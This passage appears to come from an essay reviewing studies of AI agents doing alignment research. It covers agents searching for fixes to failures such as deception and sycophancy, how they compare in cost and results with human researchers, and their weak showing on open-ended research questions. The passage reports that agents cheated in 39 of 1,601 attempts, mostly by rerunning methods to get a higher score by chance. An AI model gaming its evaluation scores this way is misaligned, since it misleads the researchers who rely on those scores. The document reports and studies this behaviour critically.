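The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that caused a statistically significant loss in the models' other abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop of about ten percentage points could go undetected. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five.

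For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues turned each idea into a working method and scored it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic does not regard this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could see their scores and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of five points, the best would look about 13 points better than it really was. Anthropic's most striking figures are that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and people closed 20%. These also exaggerate the difference, because the 85% is an average of the agents' best results over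 several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six people's ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

The experiment still shows that extra labour can be very effective when a quick test exists, and that the labour does not have to be human. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. Hiring many more people to do the same kind of search would therefore be hard to justify. Anthropic suggests having agents find promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues add that people would choose or build the tests.

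However, adding more agents did not produce many different approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. This did little harm because the technique worked and the agents could keep improving it. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. In one comparison, agents that could read each other's findings closed 23.3% of the gap and those that could not closed 17.1%, but each figure comes from a single run. Sharing results is less risky here than in Zollman's model because anyone who doubts a method can quickly retest it.

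Good scores can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and the agents could only work on failures that had a test.

In an earlier experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers at this too. The problem is closer to the one people will face with AI more capable than themselves, but it became suitable for agents only after someone had found a way to score solutions.

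### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without a fixed score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the agent's work. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and graphics processors for its experiments.

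The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, and gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time defending the conclusion that nothing would work. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors found, but the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

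More hours of the same labour would probably not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues expect they would have produced longer papers with the same central faults. When they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way, although it found better data.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. The study also had no comparison group of people given six days to answer the same questions. The original papers took months of work, so a capable researcher might also have failed in six days.

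The result still helps show which kind of labour is scarce. If engineering takes up 60% of a researcher's time and agents do all of it, the researcher can complete at most 2.5 times as many projects. To go faster, the field needs more people who can choose good questions and recognise when an approach has failed. A recruit who can only write code would add little to such a field, but one with good judgement could add more than before, because agents could carry out their ideas.
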